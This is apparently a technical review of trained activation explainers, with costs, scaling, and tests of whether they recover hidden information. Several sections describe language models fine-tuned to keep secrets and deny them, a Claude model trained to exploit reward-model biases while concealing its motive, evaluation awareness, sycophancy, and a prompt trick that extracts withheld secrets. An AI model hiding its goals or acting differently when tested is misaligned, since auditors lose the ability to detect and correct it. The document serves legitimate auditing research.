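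In both experiments, the explainer is a copy of the subject, so the two grow together. A larger subject may carry more information about the persona into the user's message. A larger explainer may be better at extracting that information, or just better at following the question. It may also predict o1-preview's prose better, which would lower the test loss even without an activation. Training each size once with randomly reassigned activations would measure that last effect.

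*Universal Activation Verbalizer* can partly separate these causes by varying the two sizes independently. Its explainers use a single activation to answer questions about a text of up to 64 tokens.

| Subject | Explainer | Validation loss | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.917 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 1.639 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 1.563 | 0.368 |
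| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | 1.505 | 0.388 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 1.679 | 0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | 1.659 | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Qwen3-4B | 1.584 | 0.377 |

Enlarging the explainer from 4 to 14 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.134 with the same subject. Enlarging the subject from 4 to 12 billion within the Gemma family lowered it by only 0.020 with the same explainer. This suggests that most of the gain comes from the explainer, though part of it may again be better guessing. Yi is larger still and has the lowest loss of the subjects read by Qwen3-4B, but it also differs from the others in training data and design. In the paper's table, Qwen3-8B is slightly ahead of Qwen3-4B on three of the four measures of answer quality, although the paper's discussion describes it as worse on all of them. The trend is therefore more regular than the discussion suggests.

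### Explaining one model with another

A small explainer for a large subject would save compute and memory, and a group could reuse it for several subjects, but it looks unattractive if the explainer's size matters more than the subject's. Karvonen and colleagues cite *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and Field, 2024) as early evidence that a trained explainer can interpret another model's activations. Li and colleagues studied how much accuracy is lost when the explainer and subject are different models.

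Several explainers were trained to describe sparse autoencoder directions in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested on new directions, whole activations and differences between two activations. For directions, an automatic judge compared the explainers' descriptions with the stored ones. For whole activations and differences, the score is 100 times the correlation between the activity predicted from the description and the measured activity.

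| Explainer | Directions | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting map | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| SelfIE, no training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

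Models closely related to the subject explain its activations about as well as the subject itself does. Qwen3-8B scores only 6 points below the subject on directions, the kind of vector it was trained on, but less than half as high on whole activations. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does worse on whole activations than the untrained method, which uses the subject itself.

The reason appears to be a mismatch of formats. Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama receive the vectors through a linear map Π, which turns the subject's format into the explainer's. Li and colleagues started it at random values or, in one version for the larger Llama, first trained it on web text to minimise

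$$\lVert h^{\text{explainer}} - \Pi\, h^{\text{subject}} \rVert$$

where both activations come from the same text. This preparation needs no labels, and it raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The version with the random map had an additional handicap, because its LoRA training could change the map only by a low-rank update, which leaves most of its random values in place. Its poor results therefore say little about whether a larger model can read a smaller one.

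A different explainer also needs more labels. With 1,024 directions per layer, Llama reached 71% of its eventual judge score, and Qwen only 35%.

In their two experiments on what changes a model's output, Li and colleagues also found that each model explained itself better than the other model did. Qwen3-8B exactly predicted 64% of the effects of patching its own activations, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted 54% of them. For the effects of removing a hint from Qwen's prompt, the figures were 83% and 58%. When Llama was the subject, it outperformed Qwen by about 7 points on both tasks.

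However, these two results have little to do with reading activations. The hint-removal test involves no injected activation, and in the patching test, Qwen scored 60% without receiving the activation, above Llama's 54% with it. A copy of the subject starts out behaving like the subject, so it can predict how the subject will respond to a prompt. This advantage would also help a model that receives only text.

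### A small explainer for a large subject

Li and colleagues did not test an explainer much smaller than its subject. The closest case was Llama-3.1-8B describing directions in Gemma-2-9B, which scored 34 with the automatic judge, compared with 43 when Gemma described its own directions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested much smaller explainers, using a small trained network, the adapter, to connect the two models. In the first stage of training, the adapter learns to make the frozen explainer reproduce the subject's input text. In the second, the adapter and a LoRA in the explainer train together on about 950,000 questions and answers.

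For Llama-3.1-8B, an explainer based on Qwen3-4B reached a BERTScore of 0.369. Llama as its own explainer, with the same kind of adapter, reached 0.379. The Activation Oracle reached 0.362 and LatentQA 0.370. An explainer half the subject's size and from a different family therefore scored about as well as the standard methods on this test. The difference from Li and colleagues' results probably comes from the alignment stage and from training on whole activations, which Li and colleagues used only for testing.

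Training a 4-billion-parameter explainer also took less time than training Gemma-3-12B to explain its own activations. Each pass through the data took 2.7 instead of 7.1 GPU-hours in the first stage, and 11.6 instead of 26.5 in the second. The total is 57% lower (author's arithmetic). The paper attributes the saving to stored activations, which let the program remove the subject model from memory, but an explainer with a third of the parameters would save about this much anyway. The small explainer's validation loss was 0.059 higher. If it was Qwen3-4B, as in the paper's other comparisons across model families, the two models split text into different tokens, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable.

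The saving is limited because the large subject model still has to process the training texts. A million examples take the following compute for a 70-billion-parameter subject read at up to 75% depth, with the text lengths assumed earlier.

| Explainer | Subject passes | Explainer training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the subject, 70B | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| Smaller model, 8B | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |

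Training the smaller explainer once takes slightly less than half the compute of training the copy, not counting the adapter. The subject passes account for more than four fifths of that compute. If the activations are stored, each further training run on the same examples takes a ninth of the compute of training the copy (author's arithmetic). A small explainer therefore saves the most compute in a project that needs many training runs.

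Keeping the explainer's LoRA frozen and training only a new adapter can shorten the second stage for a new subject. This lowered the score for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.369 to 0.346 and left the score for Qwen3-4B almost unchanged. As with the adapters of Pepper and colleagues, this mainly reduces the number of trained weights and saves little compute per example. Each layer the explainer reads from also needs its own adapter.

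These tests cover topics, facts and sentiments stated in a short text, and the first stage trains the explainer to reconstruct texts of this kind. The tests don't show that a small explainer can describe information stored in a large subject model but absent from its input and output. For auditing, using a copy of the subject as the explainer is still safer when memory allows.

### Reusing an explainer on fine-tuned subjects

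A fine-tuned version of the subject usually doesn't need a new explainer. Karvonen and colleagues used a single oracle for Gemma-2-9B on 20 models with different secret words, and on models with a hidden belief about the user's gender and models trained on harmful advice. Training a separate oracle for each of the 20 secret-word models would have taken 240 GPU-hours and cost $720. For a 70-billion-parameter subject, training 20 oracles would take 1,800 GPU-hours and cost $5,400 (author's arithmetic).

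Reuse works because light fine-tuning changes the activations' content more than their format. The results for Llama's close relatives fit this explanation. On the same text, activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 85% similar to the original model's, compared with 0.1% for Qwen. The instruction-tuned version also explained the original nearly as well as the original explained itself.

Karvonen and colleagues caution that their fine-tuned models each differ from the original in only a few behaviours, and that real post-training changes a model in more ways. A subject model that has gone through long reinforcement learning may differ more from the original. Comparing the two models' activations on a few hundred texts takes only forward passes and would give an early warning of such drift.

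Bauer and colleagues suggest training oracles directly on activations from fine-tuned models, to make the oracles better at finding what fine-tuning changed. This would be expensive because it requires creating many fine-tuned models first, since an oracle trained on only two or three could memorise their particular secrets.

For one test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned each subject on 500 texts about each of 100 invented people. If each text has 200 tokens, one pass over all of them takes 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA, about a tenth of the oracle's training run. Fine-tuning a hundred such models would take ten times as much compute as training the oracle, and the ratio is the same at 70 billion parameters (author's arithmetic). The oracle's program also has to run each fine-tuned model separately, because two models can't share a subject pass. Storing the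 fine-tuned models is manageable only as LoRA adapters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a hundred rank-64 adapters take up about 170 GB, while a hundred complete copies would take up 14 TB.

### A budget for 8 and 70 billion parameters

The following budget is for training an Activation Oracle on chain-of-thought questions instead of the LatentQA dialogues. It assumes 64,000 questions at 3 cents each, 30 million tokens generated by the subject model, $3 per GPU-hour on either type of processor, and the training times that Karvonen and colleagues measured. It also assumes that generating text uses the processor as inefficiently as training does.

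| Item | 8B: GPU-hours | 8B: cost | 70B: GPU-hours | 70B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from an outside model | – | $1,920 | – | $1,920 |
| Text written by the subject | 1.5 | $5 | 13 | $40 |
| Layer search, nine runs | 90 | $270 | 810 | $2,430 |
| Learning-rate search, six runs | 60 | $180 | 540 | $1,620 |
| Final recipe, three random seeds | 30 | $90 | 270 | $810 |
| Total | about 180 | $2,465 | about 1,630 | $6,820 |

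The 70-billion-parameter subject is 8.75 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter one, but the project costs only 2.8 times as much because the price of the questions stays the same. The questions make up 78% of the smaller budget and 28% of the larger one. The best way to save money is to use free labels at 8 billion parameters and to do fewer or shorter runs at 70 billion. All totals are the author's own calculations and leave out salaries, failed runs and testing.

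Running the searches on 5 million tokens instead of 65 million cuts their cost to $35 and $310, and the totals to about $2,050 and $3,080. Also using the free LatentQA dialogues and web text cuts the totals to $125 and $1,120, but lowers scores on AObench. A single run with published settings costs $30 and $270.

These figures already include the passes through the subject model. Storing the activations for the learning-rate search would save about 165 GPU-hours, or $500, with a 70-billion-parameter subject, nine times as much as with an 8-billion-parameter one. The files would only be twice as large, so storing activations becomes more worthwhile as the subject grows.

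Using three seeds is a compromise between cost and reliability. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, five repeats of one training stage gave a validation loss of 1.843 with a spread of only 0.001, so a single run is enough to measure loss. Scores on open-ended questions vary more, so Bauer and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with three seeds. At 70 billion parameters, each additional seed costs $270, and a group that only needs a working oracle can skip the repeats.

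Most settings found by searching on an 8-billion-parameter model seem to carry over to a larger one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* applied the original recipe unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the oracle scored 84% to 93% on three kinds of classification it had not trained on, where chance is 50%. The write layer is an exception, because the choice between the first two layers affected the training loss only on Llama-3.3-70B. A search on the small models alone would have missed this, so a short comparison at full size is worthwhile for at least the write layer. Two runs of 5 million tokens cost about $42.

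## Testing the explainer on hidden information with known answers

To test whether an explainer is useful to an auditor, researchers can give the subject model a fact, keep it out of the text that other readers can see, and ask the explainer for it. This is a better test than training loss, which can be low even if the explainer isn't useful. Because the researchers chose the fact, they can mark each answer right or wrong. They also need to try a text-only method, since a fact that anyone could guess from the subject's replies wasn't well hidden.

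The easiest way to hide a fact is to put it in an earlier part of the prompt, which the subject processes but whose activations the explainer doesn't receive. Researchers can also ask about general knowledge, such as the currency of a country that the text only names. The most realistic test uses a fact that exists only in the subject's weights, put there by fine-tuning.

### Personas in a system prompt

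Pan and colleagues used a system prompt to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct pretend to be a certain person or character. They then sent it five ordinary instructions from a public dataset, using the same five for every persona. The explainer received activations from the user's messages only. The easy list had 25 fictional characters, scientists and political figures, including Barbie and Genghis Khan, and the hard list had 25 scientists. They asked the explainer to name the assistant's persona for the easy list and the assistant's most famous discovery for the hard list. GPT-4 then matched each answer to a name on the list. None of the names had appeared in the explainer's training.

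They tested SelfIE, the untrained method, the same way. For a comparison without activations, GPT-4 read the whole dialogue, including the subject's replies, and picked the name directly.

The trained explainer identified 92% of the personas on the hard list and 100% on the easy one. It beat GPT-4 by 18.7 and 2.7 percentage points, which puts GPT-4 at about 73% and 97%, and it beat SelfIE by 77.3 and 76 points. All four gaps are multiples of 1/75, as they would be if the researchers ran each list three times. In that case, the explainer's lead over GPT-4 is 14 identifications out of 75 on the hard list and two on the easy list, where the difference could be due to chance (author's arithmetic).

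In one example, the subject played Claude Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker. That fits Alan Turing equally well, and GPT-4 could not distinguish the two from the text. The explainer's answers were more specific to Shannon. However, the results for Gemma-3-4b-it don't support the idea that activations help most when the personas are similar. GPT-4 identified 76% of the personas on each list, and the explainer led by 14 points on the easy list but only 4 on the hard one.

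The scoring was generous to every method because whenever GPT-4 picked a wrong name, the researchers added material from another dialogue and let it choose again. A real auditor doesn't learn after each attempt whether the answer was right. With five attempts and no repeated guesses, random choice finds the right name among 25 in 20% of cases (author's arithmetic). If the published scores include all the attempts, SelfIE's 15% and 24% on Llama are no better than guessing.

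GPT-4 also saw only fixed replies and couldn't question the subject. The system prompt didn't tell the subject to keep its persona secret, so a direct question might have revealed it. The test is good evidence that the explainer can read information the subject carried into the user's messages, but it doesn't show that an auditor needs activations to get that information.

### Facts about a named subject

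In the relation-extraction test, the explainer receives the activations of a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and a question about Italy's currency. The scores below are percentages averaged over the first 15 layers.

| Relation | Linear probe | Patchscope | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country – currency | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| Food – country | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Athlete – position | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
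| Athlete – sport | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Product – company | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Star – constellation | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

The probe outscores the explainer only on athletes' positions, by 10.7 points. That gap is slightly larger than the combined 99% margin of about 9.4 (author's arithmetic), so it is probably not noise. The probe may do better because it chooses from a short, fixed list of positions, while the explainer has to produce the expected term in its own words. But that would not explain why the probe does worse on sports. The probe scores also come from another group's work on GPT-J, so the comparison within each row is rough.

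These facts are only weakly hidden. The explainer is a copy of the subject, so once it identifies Italy from the activations, it can supply the euro from its own weights. A right answer shows that the explainer identified the country, but not that the activations contained the currency.

### Secrets that exist only in the weights

Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem of shared knowledge by testing their oracles on models fine-tuned to hold secrets. They had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, so the oracles could not have learned the secrets beforehand. The fine-tuned models come from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński et al., 2025).

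For the secret-word test, Cywiński and colleagues trained 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each to guide the user towards one word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The word didn't appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. For the gender test, they trained the same base model on answers that fit a user of one gender, and also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. In both cases, 90% of the training data was ordinary chat, to keep the secret from dominating the activations. The third test uses a Llama-3.3-70B that follows an instruction written in base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits, and never reveals its contents.

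| Test | Message to the subject | Question to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | A demand to reveal the word | What the secret word is |
| User's gender | Which gender it has on file for the user | Whether the text refers to a male or a female |
| Encoded instruction | A request to show the hidden constraint | What the hidden instruction says, word for word |

The subject's reply to each message does not reveal the hidden information. The oracle receives the message's activations and answers one question. The earlier methods used hand-tuned procedures of up to four steps, and gave an auditing agent five tools that read the model's internals and five that only exchange text with it.

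Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads the model's internals. That method was based on the logit lens, which turns an intermediate activation directly into next-token probabilities. The oracle scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52% for the best internal method. It was right about gender 97% of the time, where chance is 50%, and also beat the best internal method, which used sparse autoencoders.

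The result for the secret word rests on only 20 words. If the oracle gets a given word either always or never, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percentage points, and the lead of 17 points is less than two standard errors of the difference. If its answers vary between prompts for the same word, the evidence is stronger (author's arithmetic). About four in five answers are wrong, and nothing marks the right ones. Still, a suggested word is useful to an auditor, who can compare it with the subject's hints.

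The encoded instruction is a different kind of secret because it appears in the prompt, written in base64. An oracle that states the instruction has probably extracted the subject's own decoding of it, which is a real achievement. But an auditor who has the prompt could decode it with a standard program and wouldn't need the oracle.

Much of this performance doesn't depend on the broad training mixture. The oracle trained on LatentQA alone roughly matched the earlier internal methods on all three tests. On the secret-word test, it matched the broadly trained oracle's whole-prompt score when it read only the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Reading from a better position therefore helped about as much on this test as adding the other 936,000 training examples, although the broadly trained oracle also did better at that position.

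### Where conversation works as well

On all three tests, the best text-only method was to have the subject continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two tests but did worse on the third. The method probably works because training taught the subject to withhold the secret when answering as the assistant, but not when writing the user's part. A developer could remove this weakness through training, which would strengthen the case for reading activations, but an auditor should try this method first because it requires no explainer.

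Karvonen and colleagues also tried detecting factual errors, on a single example. Qwen3-8B gave 14 details about the film *Her*, three of them false. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of which were false. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own answer worked about as well. The researchers didn't pursue the idea further, and they conclude that activation oracles may not be the best approach to many practical problems.

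### An audit with an open question

The questions in the secret-keeping tests contain strong hints about what is hidden, because an auditor who asks for a secret word must already suspect that there is one. Karvonen and colleagues removed these hints in another test. They made six subject models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B separately on risky financial advice, encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, and bad medical advice. Half of each training set was ordinary chat.

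1. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.
2. They subtract one model's activations from the other's at the first ten tokens.
3. The oracle receives the differences and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" It answers ten times.
4. An agent based on GPT-5 reads the ten answers, may also question both models, and writes a hypothesis about the fine-tuning.
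5. GPT-5-mini grades the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

A grade of 1 means no valid information and 2 means roughly the right topic. Higher grades require noticing that something is wrong with the advice or the model. The oracle averaged about 2, the same as the Activation Difference Lens, an existing method that combines Patchscopes with steering. Both slightly outperformed agents that could only talk to the models. The oracle was more convenient here because it needed no tuning, whereas the lens needs about 100 trial outputs to tune its steering strength for each task. The oracle had also never trained on activation differences.

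Karvonen and colleagues argue that a score of 2 is close to the maximum achievable, because five of the six models behaved normally outside their narrow topic. Only the Qwen model trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers to general questions, 18% of the time. But under the rubric, an agent earns a 4 for identifying the topic and recognising that something is unsafe. They also report that the chat data preserved the harmful behaviour within the topic, so an agent that had learned the topic was finance could have asked for investment advice and seen the risky reply. A score of 2 therefore leaves more room for improvement than they suggest.

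### A model trained to hide its motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on a more elaborate secret. The subject was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. These include a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the subject to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

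An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the subject with different sets of tools. To succeed, it had to find the root cause of the subject's strange habits, which is that the subject exploits what it knows are documented flaws in reward models. Listing the habits was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the model's grades matched their own on 22 reports.

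In a typical success, the agent asks for a recipe, notices the chocolate in it, and applies the autoencoder across the reply. Some of the autoencoder's explanations describe the chocolate as a case of known reward-model biases. How much the autoencoder helped depended on what else the agent could search.

| Training data the agent could search | With the natural language autoencoder | With a sparse autoencoder |
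|---|---|---|
| None | Could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| First-stage documents only | No gain over search alone | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

The top row has the most valuable result, because outside auditors rarely have a developer's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not seen earlier tools succeed reliably without it. In the middle row, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, so the explanations mainly distracted it. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect a strange habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

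The choice of layer made the task easier than auditing an unknown model. The researchers read activations from just before the midpoint because earlier work on the same subject model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they trained autoencoders two thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in their other tests, the explanations mentioned specific biases but not the underlying concept. Without the earlier finding, an auditor might easily have trained at the wrong layer and missed the cause.

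The autoencoder starts as a copy of the fine-tuned subject, so its weights already contain the invented study. When an explanation mentions the study, the information may come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training the autoencoder brings out the subject's latent knowledge, which is compatible with either source. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish these possibilities. The source hardly matters to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it matters for judging whether the method reads activations. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles don't have this ambiguity because they start from the original model.

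One oracle, which cost about $36 to train, served all 20 secret-word models. Training a separate autoencoder for each model, at the $510 estimated earlier for an 8-billion-parameter subject, would cost over $10,000 (author's arithmetic).

### Choosing positions and prompts without the answers

The score on a hidden-information test depends on which activations the explainer receives and how the researcher words the question. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping test and chose between them on a separate set of validation prompts. Choosing on the test prompts themselves would inflate the score, because the winner is partly the wording that happened to be lucky. For k equally good settings, the expected inflation is

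$$\Delta \approx m_k \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of independent questions, and m_k is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. With p = 0.21 and n = 100, the better of two settings looks about 2 points too good and the best of ten about 6 (author's arithmetic, assuming that the settings' errors are independent).

Settings checked only on separate validation prompts can still be specific to particular secrets. For example, a position chosen on the models for "gold" and "moon" may work only for those words, and testing it on other prompts to the same two models would not reveal this. It is better to set aside whole models, for example by choosing all settings on five of the secret-word models and reporting the score on the other fifteen.

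The natural positions to try are those where the subject is likely to gather information. Karvonen and colleagues tried the marker before the assistant's reply for the word and the gender, and the end of the tag for the encoded instruction, but using a single position helped only with the secret word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found mentions of reward-model bias most often at the marker, so it is worth checking separately in any audit. An auditor of an unknown model has no known answers for judging which positions work best, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using the whole prompt by default.

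A reasonable procedure is to choose the layer, positions and questions using models whose hidden information is known, then use the same ones on the model under investigation. This works only to the extent that the practice models resemble that model.

Running such tests takes little compute. If each question involves 150 tokens in total, 100 questions to each of the 20 secret-word models take about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, less than 0.2% of an oracle's training run. Training the subject models takes far more. By the earlier estimate, one pass over the texts about 100 invented people takes about a tenth of the compute of an oracle's training run, and Karvonen and colleagues made three passes for each subject (author's arithmetic). Using the published secret-keeping models avoids this training but requires an explainer for Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3.3-70B.

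### From one trained behaviour to ordinary post-training

A model fine-tuned on one behaviour is an easy test for an explainer. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues found that such training leaves a signal even at the first few tokens of unrelated text. Karvonen and colleagues added chat data because it weakens this signal, but the subject model still differs from the original in only one notable way, whereas ordinary post-training changes a model's tone, knowledge, refusals, coding and much else at once.

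The comparison of two models' activations shows the problem most clearly. If post-training makes m separate changes, the difference between the activations is roughly their sum:

$$\delta = \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_m$$

The oracle's injection formula scales the total to a fixed length. When m = 1, the whole vector is about the one behaviour. When there are 100 changes of equal size at right angles, each has a tenth of the vector's length and contributes 1% of its squared length (author's arithmetic). An oracle that can name the topic of a change when it is the only one may well fail when it is one of 100. High scores on single-behaviour models are therefore best treated as an upper limit on what to expect from an ordinary model.

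Explanations are harder to check in ordinary models, because nobody planted the answer, but researchers can sometimes confirm them afterwards. When an early Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the autoencoder's explanations led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. This is stronger evidence of practical value than finding another planted secret, although it is a single case and they chose which cases to present.

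When no such confirmation is possible, they change the situation and check whether the explanations change as expected. They did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They explained 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any explanation clearly referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the flagged share or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried.

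The direction of these changes supports the method, but the rates mean little because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the explanations showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own text did. A low rate therefore can't show that a model is unaware.

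## Telling decoded information from guesses

A test with a planted fact shows whether an explainer's answer is right, but not where the answer came from. Suppose researchers fine-tune a subject model on texts about Mohammad Aziz, an invented man from Pakistan. They run the subject model on the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", give the activations to an explainer and ask which country the man comes from. The explainer answers "Pakistan".

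The activations may have contained the country, Pakistan. But the explainer could also have recovered only the name Aziz from them and inferred the country from its own knowledge, as any reader of the sentence could. Its answer would then be the same even if the subject had learned that Aziz was French. Recovering the text from activations is called text inversion, and it gives an auditor who already has the text nothing new. The explainer may even have ignored the activations and guessed a country that is often right for questions of this kind, and the wording of its answer would not distinguish that guess from a decoded fact.

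### What the text alone gives away

Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, repeated the test in which an explainer states a fact about a named subject, such as a country's currency. They trained an explainer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Latent Interpretation Tuning and compared it with two alternatives. In the first, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama the original text and the question, with no activations. In the second, they trained another copy to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave its reconstructions to the ordinary copy. The scores are percentages.

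| Relation | Explainer | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country – currency | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Food – country | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete – position | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete – sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Product – company | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Star – constellation | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The explainer was significantly better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on food. Some of its lead on athletes may reflect answer style, because an answer counted only if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens, and an ordinary chat model often takes longer to reach it. With a second model, Ministral-8B, the text-only version averaged 68% and the explainer 61%. Trained explainers did beat Patchscopes on this test, as described earlier, but that doesn't show that they read the subject's knowledge.

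Text inversion is easy when an explainer receives the activations from every position. In one example, the explainer reconstructed a phrase about a release in the United States on May 2, 2003 word for word. When it received only a single activation, its reconstruction gave the date as September 23, 2003. Text inversion is harder from a single position because the activation preserves the kind of text but often loses the details.

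### People who don't exist

To rule out text inversion and shared knowledge, Millicent Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people. Each has six attributes: country, food, drink, music, sport and board game. The researchers fine-tuned subject models on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, then ran them on "My name is" followed by a name. The explainer had never trained on data about these people.

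The dataset has three versions. In the original, attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the same attributes are reassigned at random, and Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are made up, including a sport called Zephyrball. The table gives the explainer's accuracy in percent. In the fourth column, the subject learned the shuffled facts, but the researchers marked the explainer's answers against the original ones.

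| Attribute | Original | Shuffled | Shuffled subject, original answers | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72 | 3 | 94 | 0 |
| Food | 19 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Music | 33 | 6 | 49 | 0 |
| Sport | 29 | 8 | 36 | 0 |
| Board game | 42 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

In the fourth column, when the subject had learned that Aziz was French, the explainer still gave the country that fits the name 94% of the time. It had recovered the name and filled in the country from its own weights. The subject itself could complete between 50% and 92% of the fantasy facts, depending on the attribute, so the zeros in the last column don't mean that it had failed to learn them.

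The untrained Patchscope did better on shuffled sports (24%) and board games (27%), but some of that may be guessing, because the generous scoring described earlier gives it 32 attempts, one for each write layer. When Millicent Li and colleagues let an ordinary Llama answer 32 times without activations, it reached 19% on both.

A further experiment reversed the setup by training the explainer, but not the subject, on the fantasy facts. A faithful explainer would have scored zero. This one averaged 27% (author's average), which can only have come from its own training and from guessing among the ten or so values of each attribute. An explainer trained on facts that its subject never learned can therefore wrongly attribute those facts to the subject.

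### A second attempt at PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on their Activation Oracles. The original dataset wasn't public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts for each. They had trained the oracles only on the unmodified subject models, and the prompt again contained only a name. A correct answer was therefore unlikely to come from text inversion, stereotypes or the oracle's own knowledge.

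On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained explainer to about 14% for one trained on the full mixture. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. With 100 people and six attributes, an open model's correct answers rose from about 30 to 84 out of 600, too large an increase for chance alone (author's arithmetic). Guessing could still account for part of the increase. Many values belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so always naming the same one would be right 3% to 5% of the time, but a popular sport may be more common and so easier to guess. Giving the trained oracle the activations for a different name would directly measure how much guessing contributes.

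It's unclear how much higher the score could go. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't train a linear probe for comparison because too few people share each value. They cite the 25% that probes reached in the earlier study, but that is a rough guide at best. Those probes were trained on 160 people with fantasy attributes and used one activation from one layer. They were tested on only 40 people, so each attribute's score has a standard error of about 7 points (author's arithmetic).

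The subjects' own recall also depended on how the question was asked. They correctly answered over 80% of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, where chance is 50%. A model that recalls a fact only when asked in a familiar form may not compute it while reading "My name is Maria Silva". In that case, the activations don't contain the fact and no explainer could find it there. However, the oracles for Qwen and Llama did better on the yes/no questions than the subjects themselves, so the activations contained some readable information that the subjects failed to use.

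### Oracles on safety tasks

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the published oracles on tasks that a safety researcher might have, mainly with Qwen3-32B as the subject model. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three tasks in which text inversion couldn't help.

The sycophancy task used questions on which Qwen chose answer A but switched to B when the user said they preferred B. Qwen's chain of thought then argued for B without mentioning the user. The oracle could barely distinguish these conversations from ones in which the user stated no preference.

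In the arithmetic task, the oracle had to predict the result before Qwen wrote any of it. It repeatedly predicted the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

For the missing-information task, the researchers wrote pairs of problems, one of which lacked a necessary fact. A complete problem might give a pool's length and width, and its counterpart only the floor area. They then picked fragments of Qwen's reasoning that could occur with either problem, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations from those fragments. Within each pair, the tokens were identical but the preceding context differed. The oracle gave the same verdict on both problems in 53 of 54 cases and never named the missing fact.

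These failures could also come from the subject model, Qwen, which may not have detected that a fact was missing or may not have carried that information into a neutral phrase. If a linear probe could separate the two sets of activations, that would indicate that the information was present and the oracle failed to decode it.

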